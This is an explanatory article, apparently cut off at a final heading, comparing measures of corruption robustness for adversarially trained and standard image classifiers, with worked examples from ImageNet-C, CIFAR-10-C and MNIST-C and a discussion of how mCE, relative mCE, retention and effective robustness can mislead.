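# Comparing the corruption robustness of adversarially trained image models when their clean accuracy differs

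## Adversarial training, image corruptions and the loss of clean accuracy

Corruption robustness is the ability of an image classifier to label images correctly when noise, blur, fog or compression has degraded them. Researchers measure it by running a trained classifier on ordinary test images and on damaged copies of them. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that the classifier labels correctly. Corruption accuracy is the same share for the damaged copies, averaged over the kinds of damage and their severity. Clean error and corruption error are the corresponding shares that it labels incorrectly.

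Adversarial training defends against tiny changes to an image that an attacker has computed to fool the classifier. It may also help against corruptions such as fog and blur, but this is hard to judge from published numbers because adversarially trained models usually have lower clean accuracy than standard models (those trained without any step meant to increase robustness). Each model's corruption accuracy depends on both its clean accuracy and how much accuracy it loses to the corruption.

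### Adversarial training

A network that classifies photographs well will often fail on one of them after a change too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attack and the defence as one problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

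Here $x$ is an image drawn from the data $D$, $y$ is its correct label and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The change to the image is $\delta$, with one entry for every colour value of every pixel. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep the average loss over the data low under this attack. Setting $\delta$ to zero gives ordinary training.

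Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so an algorithm called projected gradient descent is used to approximate the solution. The algorithm starts somewhere inside the permitted region, computes which change in the pixels raises the loss fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and moves the image back to the edge of the region if the step went outside it. After several steps, the training procedure updates the weights on the altered image as it would on any other, then moves to the next batch. A faster variant takes a single step. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, estimate that this variant requires about twice as much computation as ordinary training and note that it works as well as the multi-step version when the permitted region is small enough.

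The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ sets the size of that region, and the norm $p$ determines how distance is measured. Under the l-infinity norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single colour value. A radius of 4/255 thus lets every value in the image change by up to four of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, so a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others. An l2 radius of 0.5 lets one colour value change by half its range, or all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image change by a little over two steps each. Interpreting $\varepsilon$ therefore requires knowing the norm and the image size. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of adversarially trained models, uses l-infinity radii of 8/255 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and 4/255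 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Kireev and colleagues point out that common corruptions lie far outside regions of this size, so the training objective does not guarantee robustness to them. The goals also differ. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as average performance over corruptions chosen without regard to the classifier, whereas adversarial robustness is performance against the worst small change for one particular classifier. Any benefit of adversarial training against fog would be a side effect, and only experiments can show whether it exists.

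### ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and MNIST-C

Most of those experiments use ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 corruption types to the ImageNet validation images. The types fall into four groups, listed here as Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, arrange them:

| Group | Corruption types |
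|---|---|
| Noise | impulse noise, shot noise, Gaussian noise |
| Blur | motion blur, zoom blur, defocus, the effect of frosted glass |
| Weather | fog, snow, frost |
| Digital | JPEG compression, pixelation, altered contrast, altered brightness, elastic stretching |

Each corruption type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. The mildest corruptions are barely visible, and the harshest can ruin an image. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity; for example, every fog cloud is unique. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

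CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to the test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels on a side and show ten kinds of object. Papers do not all average over the same corruption types, so two figures for accuracy on CIFAR-10-C may come from different tests. Wang and colleagues count 19 types, while Kireev and colleagues evaluate on 15. The four extra types are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation, which Hendrycks and Dietterich supply for ImageNet-C as a separate validation set.

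To build MNIST-C, Mu and Gilmer (2019) started with 31 corruptions of MNIST, a set of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits, and kept 15. Seven are adapted from the ImageNet-C family, including shot noise, motion blur and fog. The others include rotations, shifts, zigzag lines drawn across the digit, and a filter that leaves only edges. Each corruption has one severity instead of five, which Mu and Gilmer tuned until it lowered the accuracy of convolutional networks while a person could still read the digit. They also dropped corruptions on which their networks behaved much alike. Because they deliberately chose and tuned the corruptions to be difficult for networks, a model's ranking on MNIST-C may not match its ranking on the photographic benchmarks, even setting aside the difference between digits and photographs.

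### Why models should not train on the test corruptions

These benchmarks estimate how well a classifier handles corruptions it did not see in training. Testing a model that was trained on the 15 test corruptions doesn't provide that estimate, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage such training and ask researchers to report any they do. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with standard cropping and mirroring. They intend the four extra corruption types for tuning.

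Mu and Gilmer measured what happens when someone ignores the rule. They took a simple convolutional network with 99.2% clean accuracy on MNIST and fine-tuned it on various mixtures of their 31 corruptions. Averaging their published results over the 15 corruptions of MNIST-C gives the following picture. (The means printed in the paper run up to half a point higher, because they count the clean test set as a sixteenth condition.)

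| Fine-tuning | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.7% |
| All corruptions except the one tested | 92.2% |
| All 31 corruptions | 97.5% |
| Only the corruption tested | 99.1% |

Training on thirty other corruptions raised accuracy on the tested one by about 1.5 percentage points on average, and adding the tested one to the mixture raised it by more than five further points. The average hides large changes in both directions. Accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56% to 87% without any shifted digits in training, while accuracy on digits with an inverted stripe fell from 91% to 75%. Training on one kind of corruption can therefore make a network worse at handling another.

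Adversarial training complies with the rule against training on the test corruptions, since none of the 15 is a perturbation computed against the network. Adding Gaussian noise to training images, another common way to improve corruption accuracy, complies less clearly because Gaussian noise is one of the 15. Part of any gain therefore comes from having trained on a test corruption.

### The cost in clean accuracy

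*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic explanation of why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. It constructs an artificial two-class problem in which a classifier cannot be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that agrees with the label 95% of the time, and a great many weak features, each a noisy number whose mean is shifted very slightly toward the label. Each weak feature is of little use alone, but averaging them cancels the noise and preserves the shift, so a classifier that uses only this average exceeds 99% clean accuracy.

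The same average is very easy to attack. With 10,000 weak features, a lean of 0.03 in each is enough to give the average its 99% accuracy. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can shift each lean from +0.03 to −0.03, so that the average points to the wrong class and accuracy drops below 1%. A change of 0.06 barely affects the strong feature. A classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without the attack, and in this setting adversarial training produces that classifier. It gives up more than four points of clean accuracy because it ignores the weak features, which are informative but easy to attack. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that on this problem any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, however much training data there is.

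This theorem is about an invented distribution and does not establish that photographs force the same choice between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues do not rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on a real benchmark. In their experiments, clean accuracy fell as the attacker's strength in training grew, at least with the full training set. With very few training images, adversarial training could instead raise clean accuracy, most visibly on MNIST.

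*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean ImageNet accuracy of the 30 adversarially trained models that RobustBench lists at an l-infinity radius of 4/255 with published accuracies for standard models of the same architectures. The adversarially trained models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The differences ranged from 20.5 points below the standard counterpart to 0.4 points above it, and only one model was more accurate than its counterpart. The ten models most robust to attack averaged 77.9% clean accuracy. Mean clean accuracy among the listed models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, though newer models also use stronger architectures.

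The 8.5-point figure is an estimate, because Bunzel took the standard accuracies from model libraries and papers and did not retrain the models under matched conditions. The two models in a pair can therefore differ in training recipe as well as in adversarial training. For some architectures, the standard accuracy comes from an older recipe although a better one exists, which would make the loss of clean accuracy look smaller than it is. The leaderboard's newest entry also dates from 2024. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports the same trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy in adversarially fine-tuned vision-language models, which handle images and text together, and calls removing it an open problem.

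Adversarially trained models also differ from one another in clean accuracy, even when they are trained at the same perturbation radius. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong ImageNet models, all trained at 4/255, whose clean accuracies range from 71.0% for a ResNet-101 to 79.7% for a much larger Swin-L. These figures come from a sample of 1,000 images and have a standard error of a little over one percentage point, far too small to explain the gap.

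### Two models and several verdicts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the difficulty with two hypothetical models. The first has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, which differs systematically from the training data, as corrupted images do. The second has 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points rather than 5, so it is unclear which model is more robust.

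Taori and colleagues want to call the first model more robust because it loses 5 points under the shift, while the other loses 14. They regard clean accuracy as a confounder because the second model's narrow lead on shifted images may come entirely from being a better classifier in general. That reading is sensible for someone studying how the shift affects a model.

The second model is the better choice for deployment. It is more accurate on any mixture of clean and shifted images, leading by 10 points if all are clean and by 1 point if all are shifted. The first model's smaller loss would matter in practice if conditions got worse than those in the test. If heavier damage doubled both losses, for example, the first model would lead by 70% to 62%. However, there is no evidence in the four numbers that losses grow in this way, so choosing the first model on that basis would be a guess.

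If the first model is the second model after adversarial training, the results are discouraging for the training method, because it lowered accuracy on both test sets. Taori and colleagues mainly pursue a further comparison, between each model's shifted accuracy and the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same clean accuracy. The four numbers are not enough for this comparison, because the expected accuracy has to come from a trend line fitted to many other models.

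Researchers have disagreed for years about whether adversarial training helps against common corruptions, and Kireev and colleagues found "no consensus" in the literature. They attribute part of the disagreement to earlier studies using publicly available models without adjusting the perturbation radius. Another part comes from differences in how papers measure robustness. Some report corruption accuracy or a score derived from corruption error, while others report how far a model's accuracy falls from its own clean result. An adversarially trained model usually corresponds to the 80% model in the example, so it can rank ahead of a standard model on the drop in accuracy even when it ranks behind on corruption accuracy.

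## What the error-based measures compute and assume

The common measures all start from the same counts of wrong answers and differ mainly in whether they ignore clean error, subtract it, or divide by it. For a model, let $e$ be the clean error and $E_c$ the error on corruption type $c$, averaged over the five severities. Let $e^{\text{ref}}$ and $E_c^{\text{ref}}$ be the same quantities for a reference model, and let $N$ be the number of corruption types, which is 15 for ImageNet-C.

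### Definitions

Corruption error is the plain average over the corruption types:

$$\bar E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}E_c$$

Some corruption types are harder than others. Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, for example. To put the types on a common scale, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* divides the error on each type by a reference model's error on that type before averaging. The result is the mean corruption error:

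$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\frac{E_c}{E_c^{\text{ref}}}$$

The reference model is AlexNet, a 2012 network with a clean error of 43.5%. Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better.

Clean error does not appear in mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich were concerned about a classifier that makes few errors on clean images but many more once the images are corrupted. Such a classifier can have a better mCE than one that makes more clean errors but degrades gracefully. They therefore added relative mCE, which compares rises in error:

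$$\text{relative mCE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\frac{E_c-e}{E_c^{\text{ref}}-e^{\text{ref}}}$$

Three simpler measures need no reference model:

$$\text{accuracy gap}=\bar E-e\qquad\text{retention}=\frac{1-\bar E}{1-e}\qquad\text{error ratio}=\frac{\bar E}{e}$$

The accuracy gap is the number of percentage points of accuracy lost to corruption, and retention is the share of clean accuracy that remains. The error ratio is the error rate on corrupted images divided by the error rate on clean images. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions* (Siedel, Shao and colleagues, 2023) uses a variant of this ratio for random noise that people can hardly see. This variant, called imperceptible corruption error (iCE), is the increase over clean error as a percentage of clean error, which equals the error ratio minus one, expressed as a percentage.

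Taori and colleagues describe two hypothetical models. The one with the smaller gap (5 points against 14) also has the higher retention (94% against 84%) and the lower error ratio (1.25 against 2.4).

### What counts as equally robust

Ranking models with different clean accuracies by one of these measures requires assuming how corruption accuracy would change with clean accuracy if robustness stayed the same. For example, AlexNet has a clean accuracy of 56.5% and a corruption accuracy of 21.1%, based on the average of its published errors over the 15 corruption types. ResNet-50, a later network, has a clean accuracy of 76.1%. The table shows the corruption accuracy ResNet-50 would need to match AlexNet on each measure.

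| Quantity held constant | Corruption accuracy needed | Change per extra point of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption error | 21.1% | 0 |
| Retention | 28.4% | 0.37 |
| Accuracy gap | 40.7% | 1 |
| Error ratio | 56.7% | 1.81 |

The actual figure for ResNet-50 is about 39.1%, so ResNet-50 is much more robust than AlexNet by retention, slightly less robust by the accuracy gap, and much less robust by the error ratio.

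Each rule assumes a different effect of corruption. A constant gap means that corruption lowers every model's accuracy by the same number of percentage points, whatever its clean accuracy. Constant retention would follow if each correctly labelled image had the same chance of still being labelled correctly after corruption in every model, and images that were already wrong stayed wrong. A constant error ratio means that corruption multiplies every model's error rate by the same factor, so a model with half the clean error of another should also have half the corruption error.

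A low error ratio is especially hard for accurate models to achieve. If a model's clean error falls from 2% to 1% while its corruption error stays at 10%, the ratio doubles from 5 to 10, although the model got better on clean images and no worse on corrupted ones. Standard models on CIFAR-10 often have clean errors below 10%, so small differences in clean error can change the ratio a lot.

mCE and relative mCE follow the same rules as corruption error and the accuracy gap, except that they give the corruption types unequal weights. Relative mCE therefore assumes that equally robust models have equal (weighted) gaps. It does not correct for clean accuracy in any more general sense, although its name may suggest that it does.

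Corruption error directly measures corruption robustness as Hendrycks and Dietterich define it. None of the rules for including clean error follows from their definition. Effective robustness, covered in the next section, replaces the assumed rule with a line fitted to the accuracies of real models.

Leaving aside the weights on corruption types, all the measures agree when one model has lower clean accuracy than another but higher corruption accuracy. That model has the smaller gap, the higher retention, the lower error ratio and the lower corruption error. The measures can disagree only when one model is better on both clean and corrupted images, as ResNet-50 is compared with AlexNet. They can therefore disagree when an adversarially trained model is less accurate on both than the standard model it came from.

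### A classifier that always gives the same answer

A classifier that always answers "goldfish" is a useful test of these measures. On ImageNet, with 1,000 equally common classes, it labels 0.1% of the images correctly whether or not they are corrupted. Its accuracy gap is zero, its retention is 100%, its error ratio is 1 and its relative mCE is zero, the same scores that an accurate model would get if corruption never affected it. It scores badly only on the measures that don't use clean error, with a corruption error of 99.9% and an mCE of about 129, far worse than AlexNet's 100.

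The same arithmetic applies to real models. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so a model's gap cannot exceed its clean accuracy. AlexNet can lose at most 56.5 points and ResNet-50 at most 76.1.

Impulse noise shows the effect of this cap. It raises AlexNet's error by 48.8 points to 92.3%, so the error could rise by only 7.7 points more. ResNet-50's error rises by about 52 points, which gives it a relative score of 107 for this corruption type, worse than AlexNet's 100. But ResNet-50 still labels about 24% of the noisy images correctly, three times AlexNet's share.

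Making a model worse can therefore improve its score. Suppose someone modifies ResNet-50 so that it gives a wrong answer on a random tenth of all images, clean or corrupted:

| Measure | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with a tenth of its answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76.1% | 68.5% |
| Corruption accuracy | 39.1% | 35.2% |
| mCE | 76.7 | 82.0 |
| Relative mCE | 105.0 | 94.5 |
| Accuracy gap | 37.0 points | 33.3 points |
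| Retention | 51% | 51% |
| Error ratio | 2.55 | 2.06 |

The spoiled network now has a better relative mCE than AlexNet, although it handles noise and blur no better than before. It lost 7.6 points of clean accuracy, close to the average loss of 8.5 points that Bunzel found for adversarially trained ImageNet models. A drop of that size could by itself noticeably shrink the gap.

Results from Siedel and colleagues show a similar pattern in a trained network. They trained a DenseNet, a network with many connections between its layers, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One version saw only ordinary training images, and another saw images with strong random noise added. This is random noise, not adversarial training, but it also lowers clean accuracy. On the 15 corruption types that are not themselves noise, the two versions compare as follows:

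| Training | Clean error | Corruption error without noise types | Accuracy gap | Retention | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.2% | 46.2% | 23.0 points | 70% | 1.99 |
| With random noise (l1 norm, radius up to 100) | 29.1% | 46.3% | 17.2 points | 76% | 1.59 |

Corruption error is practically unchanged, but the gap, retention and error ratio all improve only because the network lost six points of clean accuracy.

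Of the same two networks, the standard version has an iCE of 12.4% and the noise-trained version has one of −0.1%, meaning that faint noise made almost no difference to the latter's errors. Multiplying back by clean error gives error rates on the faintly noisy images of 26.1% for the standard version and 29.1% for the noise-trained version, so the standard version is still more accurate. Siedel and colleagues propose iCE as a minimum requirement because noise that people can hardly see should not change a classifier's performance. It is reasonable for that purpose, but a lower iCE does not mean that a model is more accurate under the noise.

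Retention accounts for the cap by dividing by clean accuracy, and it did not give the spoiled ResNet-50 a better score. However, when there are few classes, it can make a less accurate model look more robust. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so if a corruption reduced every model to guessing, a model with 90% clean accuracy would have a retention of 11%, and a model with 60% clean accuracy would have a retention of 17%.

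### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich used mCE and relative mCE to test whether progress in image classification from AlexNet to ResNet had also improved robustness. They tested seven networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. The table below lists their figures for clean error, mCE and relative mCE. The remaining columns are calculated from their scores for each corruption type. Because those scores are rounded, the calculated values could be off by about a tenth of a point.

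| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Corruption error | Accuracy gap | Retention | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.9% | 35.4 | 37% | 1.81 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 | 82.1% | 40.3 | 31% | 1.96 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 | 73.9% | 42.9 | 38% | 2.38 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 | 67.0% | 36.8 | 47% | 2.22 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 | 70.2% | 42.6 | 41% | 2.54 |
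| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 | 64.6% | 38.8 | 48% | 2.50 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 60.9% | 37.0 | 51% | 2.55 |

ResNet-50 has the best mCE in the table, clearly better than ResNet-18's. Its relative mCE is slightly worse than ResNet-18's, and AlexNet's is better than both. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains in corruption robustness mostly reflect gains in accuracy, and that from AlexNet to ResNet robustness "in itself has barely changed". In their figure caption, they even suggest that it declined.

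"Barely changed" is a fair description of the accuracy gap, which grew by only 1.6 points between AlexNet and ResNet-50 while clean accuracy rose by almost 20, but it depends on the constant-gap rule. Other measures support different conclusions from the same experiment. Retention rose from 37% to 51%, which is substantial progress, since corruption destroys about 63% of AlexNet's correct answers but only 49% of ResNet-50's. The error ratio shows a clear decline in robustness, with ResNet-50 having the highest ratio of the seven models.

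The gap between a model's corrupted and clean error cannot exceed its clean accuracy, and this limit also favours AlexNet here. On five of the 15 corruption types, AlexNet's accuracy is already below 15% and cannot fall much further, which makes it hard for another model to score better on relative mCE. ResNet-50 labels many more corrupted images correctly, and this result is firmer because it requires no assumption about how robustness should scale with clean accuracy.

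The conclusion also applies only to these older designs. In the same paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks that combine features from more of their layers or parallel branches. DenseNet-121 has a clean error of 25.6%, slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but a lower mCE (73.4) and a much lower relative mCE (92.8). This is the easy case described above, in which the model that is less accurate on clean images does better on corrupted ones. ResNeXt-101, the best network they report, has a clean error of 21.0%, an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1, so higher clean accuracy need not come with a larger gap.

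### The weights hidden in the denominators

Dividing by a reference model's error before averaging gives each corruption type a weight. The smaller AlexNet's error on a type, the more one additional point of error on that type adds to the score. In relative mCE the denominator is AlexNet's rise over its clean error of 43.5%, which varies much more between types than the error itself. A selection of types shows the range:

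| Corruption type | AlexNet's error | Rise over clean error | Added to mCE by one more point of error | Added to relative mCE by one more point of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 13.0 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 17.2 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Elastic stretching | 64.6% | 21.1 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 28.3 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 38.4 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
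| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 48.8 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

In relative mCE, a point lost on brightness counts nearly four times as much as a point lost on impulse noise, compared with about 1.6 times as much in mCE. Brightness, JPEG compression and elastic stretching make up 37% of the total weight in relative mCE, compared with 20% if all 15 corruption types counted equally.

A single corruption type can noticeably change a model's relative mCE. JPEG compression raises the error of SqueezeNet, a compact network with roughly AlexNet's clean accuracy, by about 39 points. It raises AlexNet's by only 17.2, so SqueezeNet's relative score for that type is 229. The same 39-point rise on impulse noise would have scored about 81. Without JPEG compression, SqueezeNet's relative mCE would be about 110 instead of 117.9.

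The weights also account for most of the difference in relative mCE between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Their average unweighted gaps are 36.8 and 37.0 points. Dividing each by AlexNet's average gap would give scores about 0.4 apart, compared with the published difference of 1.1. ResNet-50 does worse than ResNet-18 on elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression, which are three of the four corruption types with the largest weights. The two networks' relative mCE scores are therefore too close to support any claim about which is more robust.

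Changing the baseline used for the division changes the weights of the corruption types and can change a ranking. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that "any baseline will do", and any baseline does put the types on a common scale. *DFM-X* (Wang, Brune and colleagues, 2023) provides an example on CIFAR-10-C with an ordinary ResNet-18 as the baseline. It compares AugMix, which trains on blends of randomly altered images, with a combination of AugMix and the paper's own method, which filters some frequencies out of 30% of the training images.

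| Training of ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 93.4% | 83.5% | 76.4 | 72.7 |
| AugMix with frequency filtering | 91.4% | 83.7% | 80.7 | 58.2 |

The combination has marginally higher corruption accuracy but a worse mCE. Neither measure uses clean error, so only the weights mCE gives to each corruption can explain the different rankings. The combination has a much better relative mCE. Its gap between clean and corruption accuracy is 2.1 points smaller, but 1.9 of those points come from lower clean accuracy.

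Weights matter especially when a training method helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. In *PDA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training reduced a VGG-16 network's average error on the noise types of CIFAR-10-C from 46% to 18%, but raised its error on the weather types from 18% to 23%. If the reference model has high error on noise and low error on weather, the measure gives a low weight to the improvement on noise and a high weight to the added error on weather.

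### Different quantities under the same names

Papers use "mCE" for several different calculations. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, divide a model's errors by AlexNet's for ImageNet-C but by another baseline model's for CIFAR-10-C. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, do not divide by a baseline's errors, and they note that this departs from the original definition.

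| Paper | What it divides by to obtain "mCE" |
|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | AlexNet's error on each type |
| Fischer and Alemi | AlexNet's error, or another baseline's on CIFAR-10-C |
| Wang and colleagues, *DFM-X* | the error of a ResNet-18 with ordinary training |
| Yu and colleagues | the error of the same network with ordinary training |
| Siedel and colleagues | 100%, which leaves a plain average over 19 types |
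| Guo and colleagues | nothing |

The choice of convention can change mCE enough to mislead readers. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 with AlexNet as the reference, but it would have an mCE of about 61 under the last two conventions in the table. A reader who found those values in two papers might think they came from networks with very different robustness. Even values that share AlexNet as the reference may not match exactly, because researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways. Fischer and Alemi therefore take both their images and their AlexNet errors from the same earlier study. They also report the plain average next to mCE.

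"Relative mCE" varies in the same way. For Guo and colleagues it is the rise in error with no denominator, which is the accuracy gap. There is also a problem with how several papers print the formula. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, write the numerator as

$$\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}-e$$

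where $E_{s,c}$ is the error at severity $s$. Read literally, this adds up five errors and subtracts clean error once, although it should subtract clean error from each of the five. The denominator has the same flaw, and the 2019 version repeats both. The survey by Wang and colleagues puts the brackets in the right place:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}-e\right)$$

Read literally, the printed formula removes only a fifth of the clean error, so its results stay close to ordinary mCE. For SqueezeNet on JPEG compression, it gives about 140 and the corrected formula gives about 230. Hendrycks and Dietterich report 229, so they used the corrected version and their results are sound. The formula for iCE has a similar mistake. Read literally, it would give a score of 83% to a model whose error did not change, whereas Siedel and colleagues report values around zero.

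The scores of Yu and colleagues seem to follow the literal reading. Each of their six relative scores for modified VGG-16 networks is within 1.5 points of the value obtained by adding up the network's errors on all 15 corruption types, subtracting its clean error once, and dividing by the same quantity for the standard network. One of these networks, trained adversarially, has a printed relative mCE of 76, although its average rise in error is 9.3 points, or 45% of the standard network's 21.0.

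## Trend lines fitted to large collections of models

Comparing models by accuracy gap, retention or error ratio requires assuming how corruption accuracy should change with clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues instead estimate this relationship from data. They test many standard models on ordinary and shifted images and fit a line through the results. A model's effective robustness, ρ, is its accuracy on the shifted images minus the accuracy the line predicts from its clean accuracy. For image corruptions, ρ can change by several points, and sometimes change sign, depending on which standard models are used to fit the line.

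### Building a line from seven models

The seven networks tested in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* are enough to show the procedure. Multiplying a network's published score for each corruption type by AlexNet's error on that type recovers the network's own error, and averaging over the 15 types gives its corruption accuracy. The remaining steps are:

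1. Plot each standard model as a point, with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and corruption accuracy on the vertical axis.
2. Rescale both axes with the logit function, $\text{logit}(a)=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.
3. Fit a straight line to the rescaled points by least squares.
4. Convert the line back to ordinary accuracies. This gives β(x), the corruption accuracy expected of a standard model with clean accuracy x.
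5. Subtract β from a model's actual corruption accuracy to obtain ρ.

In symbols, with slope $w$, intercept $b$, and expit as the inverse of the logit:

$$\beta(x)=\text{expit}\big(w\,\text{logit}(x)+b\big)\qquad\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

The line fitted to the seven networks has a slope of 1.05 and an intercept of −1.74. ResNet-18, for example, has a clean accuracy of 69.8%, which has a logit of 0.84. The line gives 1.05 × 0.84 − 1.74 = −0.86, which converts to a predicted accuracy of 29.8% on the corrupted images. ResNet-18 labels 33.0% of them correctly, so its ρ is +3.2 points.

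| Network | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Expected from the line (β) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 21.1% | 18.7% | +2.4 |
| SqueezeNet | 58.2% | 17.9% | 19.9% | −2.0 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 26.1% | 28.9% | −2.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 33.0% | 29.8% | +3.2 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 29.8% | 32.6% | −2.8 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% | +0.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 39.1% | 37.3% | +1.8 |

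One reason to rescale the axes is that accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line on the original axes would eventually predict impossible values. Another is that equal steps in percentage points don't represent equal progress. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, and on the logit scale it is about as large a step as going from 50% to 67%. Taori and colleagues chose the logit because it gave the best linear fits in their experiments. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the probit, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the ends of the scale in much the same way. The paper reports that either function makes the trends substantially more linear.

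Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the line fitted to the seven models rises by 18.5 points while clean accuracy rises by 19.6, so these networks nearly follow the constant-gap rule. A different set of standard models can give a different rule.

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 show why. Their clean accuracies differ by less than a point, but their corruption accuracies differ by about seven. The line passes between them, so neither network is where the line predicts. Suppose someone drew the line through the two ResNets alone, or through VGG-11 and VGG-19 alone, and then used it to judge an adversarially trained model with 60% clean accuracy and 25% corruption accuracy:

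| Models that define the line | Expected corruption accuracy at 60% clean accuracy | ρ of the hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 and VGG-19 | 18.5% | +6.5 |
| All seven | 21.2% | +3.8 |
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 25.6% | −0.6 |

Two models are too few for a reliable baseline, but the disagreement comes from a real difference between the architectures. If the hypothetical model is a ResNet, the line through the two ResNets is arguably the most relevant of the three, and the model has no effective robustness relative to that line.

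### Relative robustness

A positive ρ does not prove that a training method helped. Spoiling a random tenth of the answers from the ResNet-50 described earlier lowers its corruption accuracy by 3.9 points, but it lowers the corruption accuracy expected from the seven-model line by 8.9 points, from 37.3% to 28.4%. The network's ρ therefore rises from +1.8 to +6.8, even though it is worse on both clean and corrupted images. This happens because the random errors remove a tenth of both its clean and corruption accuracy, while the drop in clean accuracy reduces the expected corruption accuracy by almost a quarter.

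Taori and colleagues guard against this with a second measure, relative robustness. For a model $f'$ made by applying an intervention to a model $f$, it is the plain difference in shifted accuracy:

$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f')-\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)$$

The spoiled ResNet-50 has a τ of −3.9 points. Taori and colleagues consider an intervention useful for robustness only if both ρ and τ are positive. If τ is positive but ρ is zero, the intervention has improved accuracy under the shift only as much as the model's higher clean accuracy would predict. If ρ is positive but τ is negative, the new model does better under the shift than its clean accuracy would predict, but worse than the model it started from.

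The definitions imply a simple relation between the two measures, where $x$ and $x'$ are the clean accuracies before and after the intervention:

$$\tau(f')=\big[\rho(f')-\rho(f)\big]+\big[\beta(x')-\beta(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain relative to the line. The second is the change in shifted accuracy expected from the change in clean accuracy alone, which is negative for most adversarially trained models. For these models, τ is positive only if the gain relative to the line exceeds the expected loss.

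### Adversarially trained models on video frames

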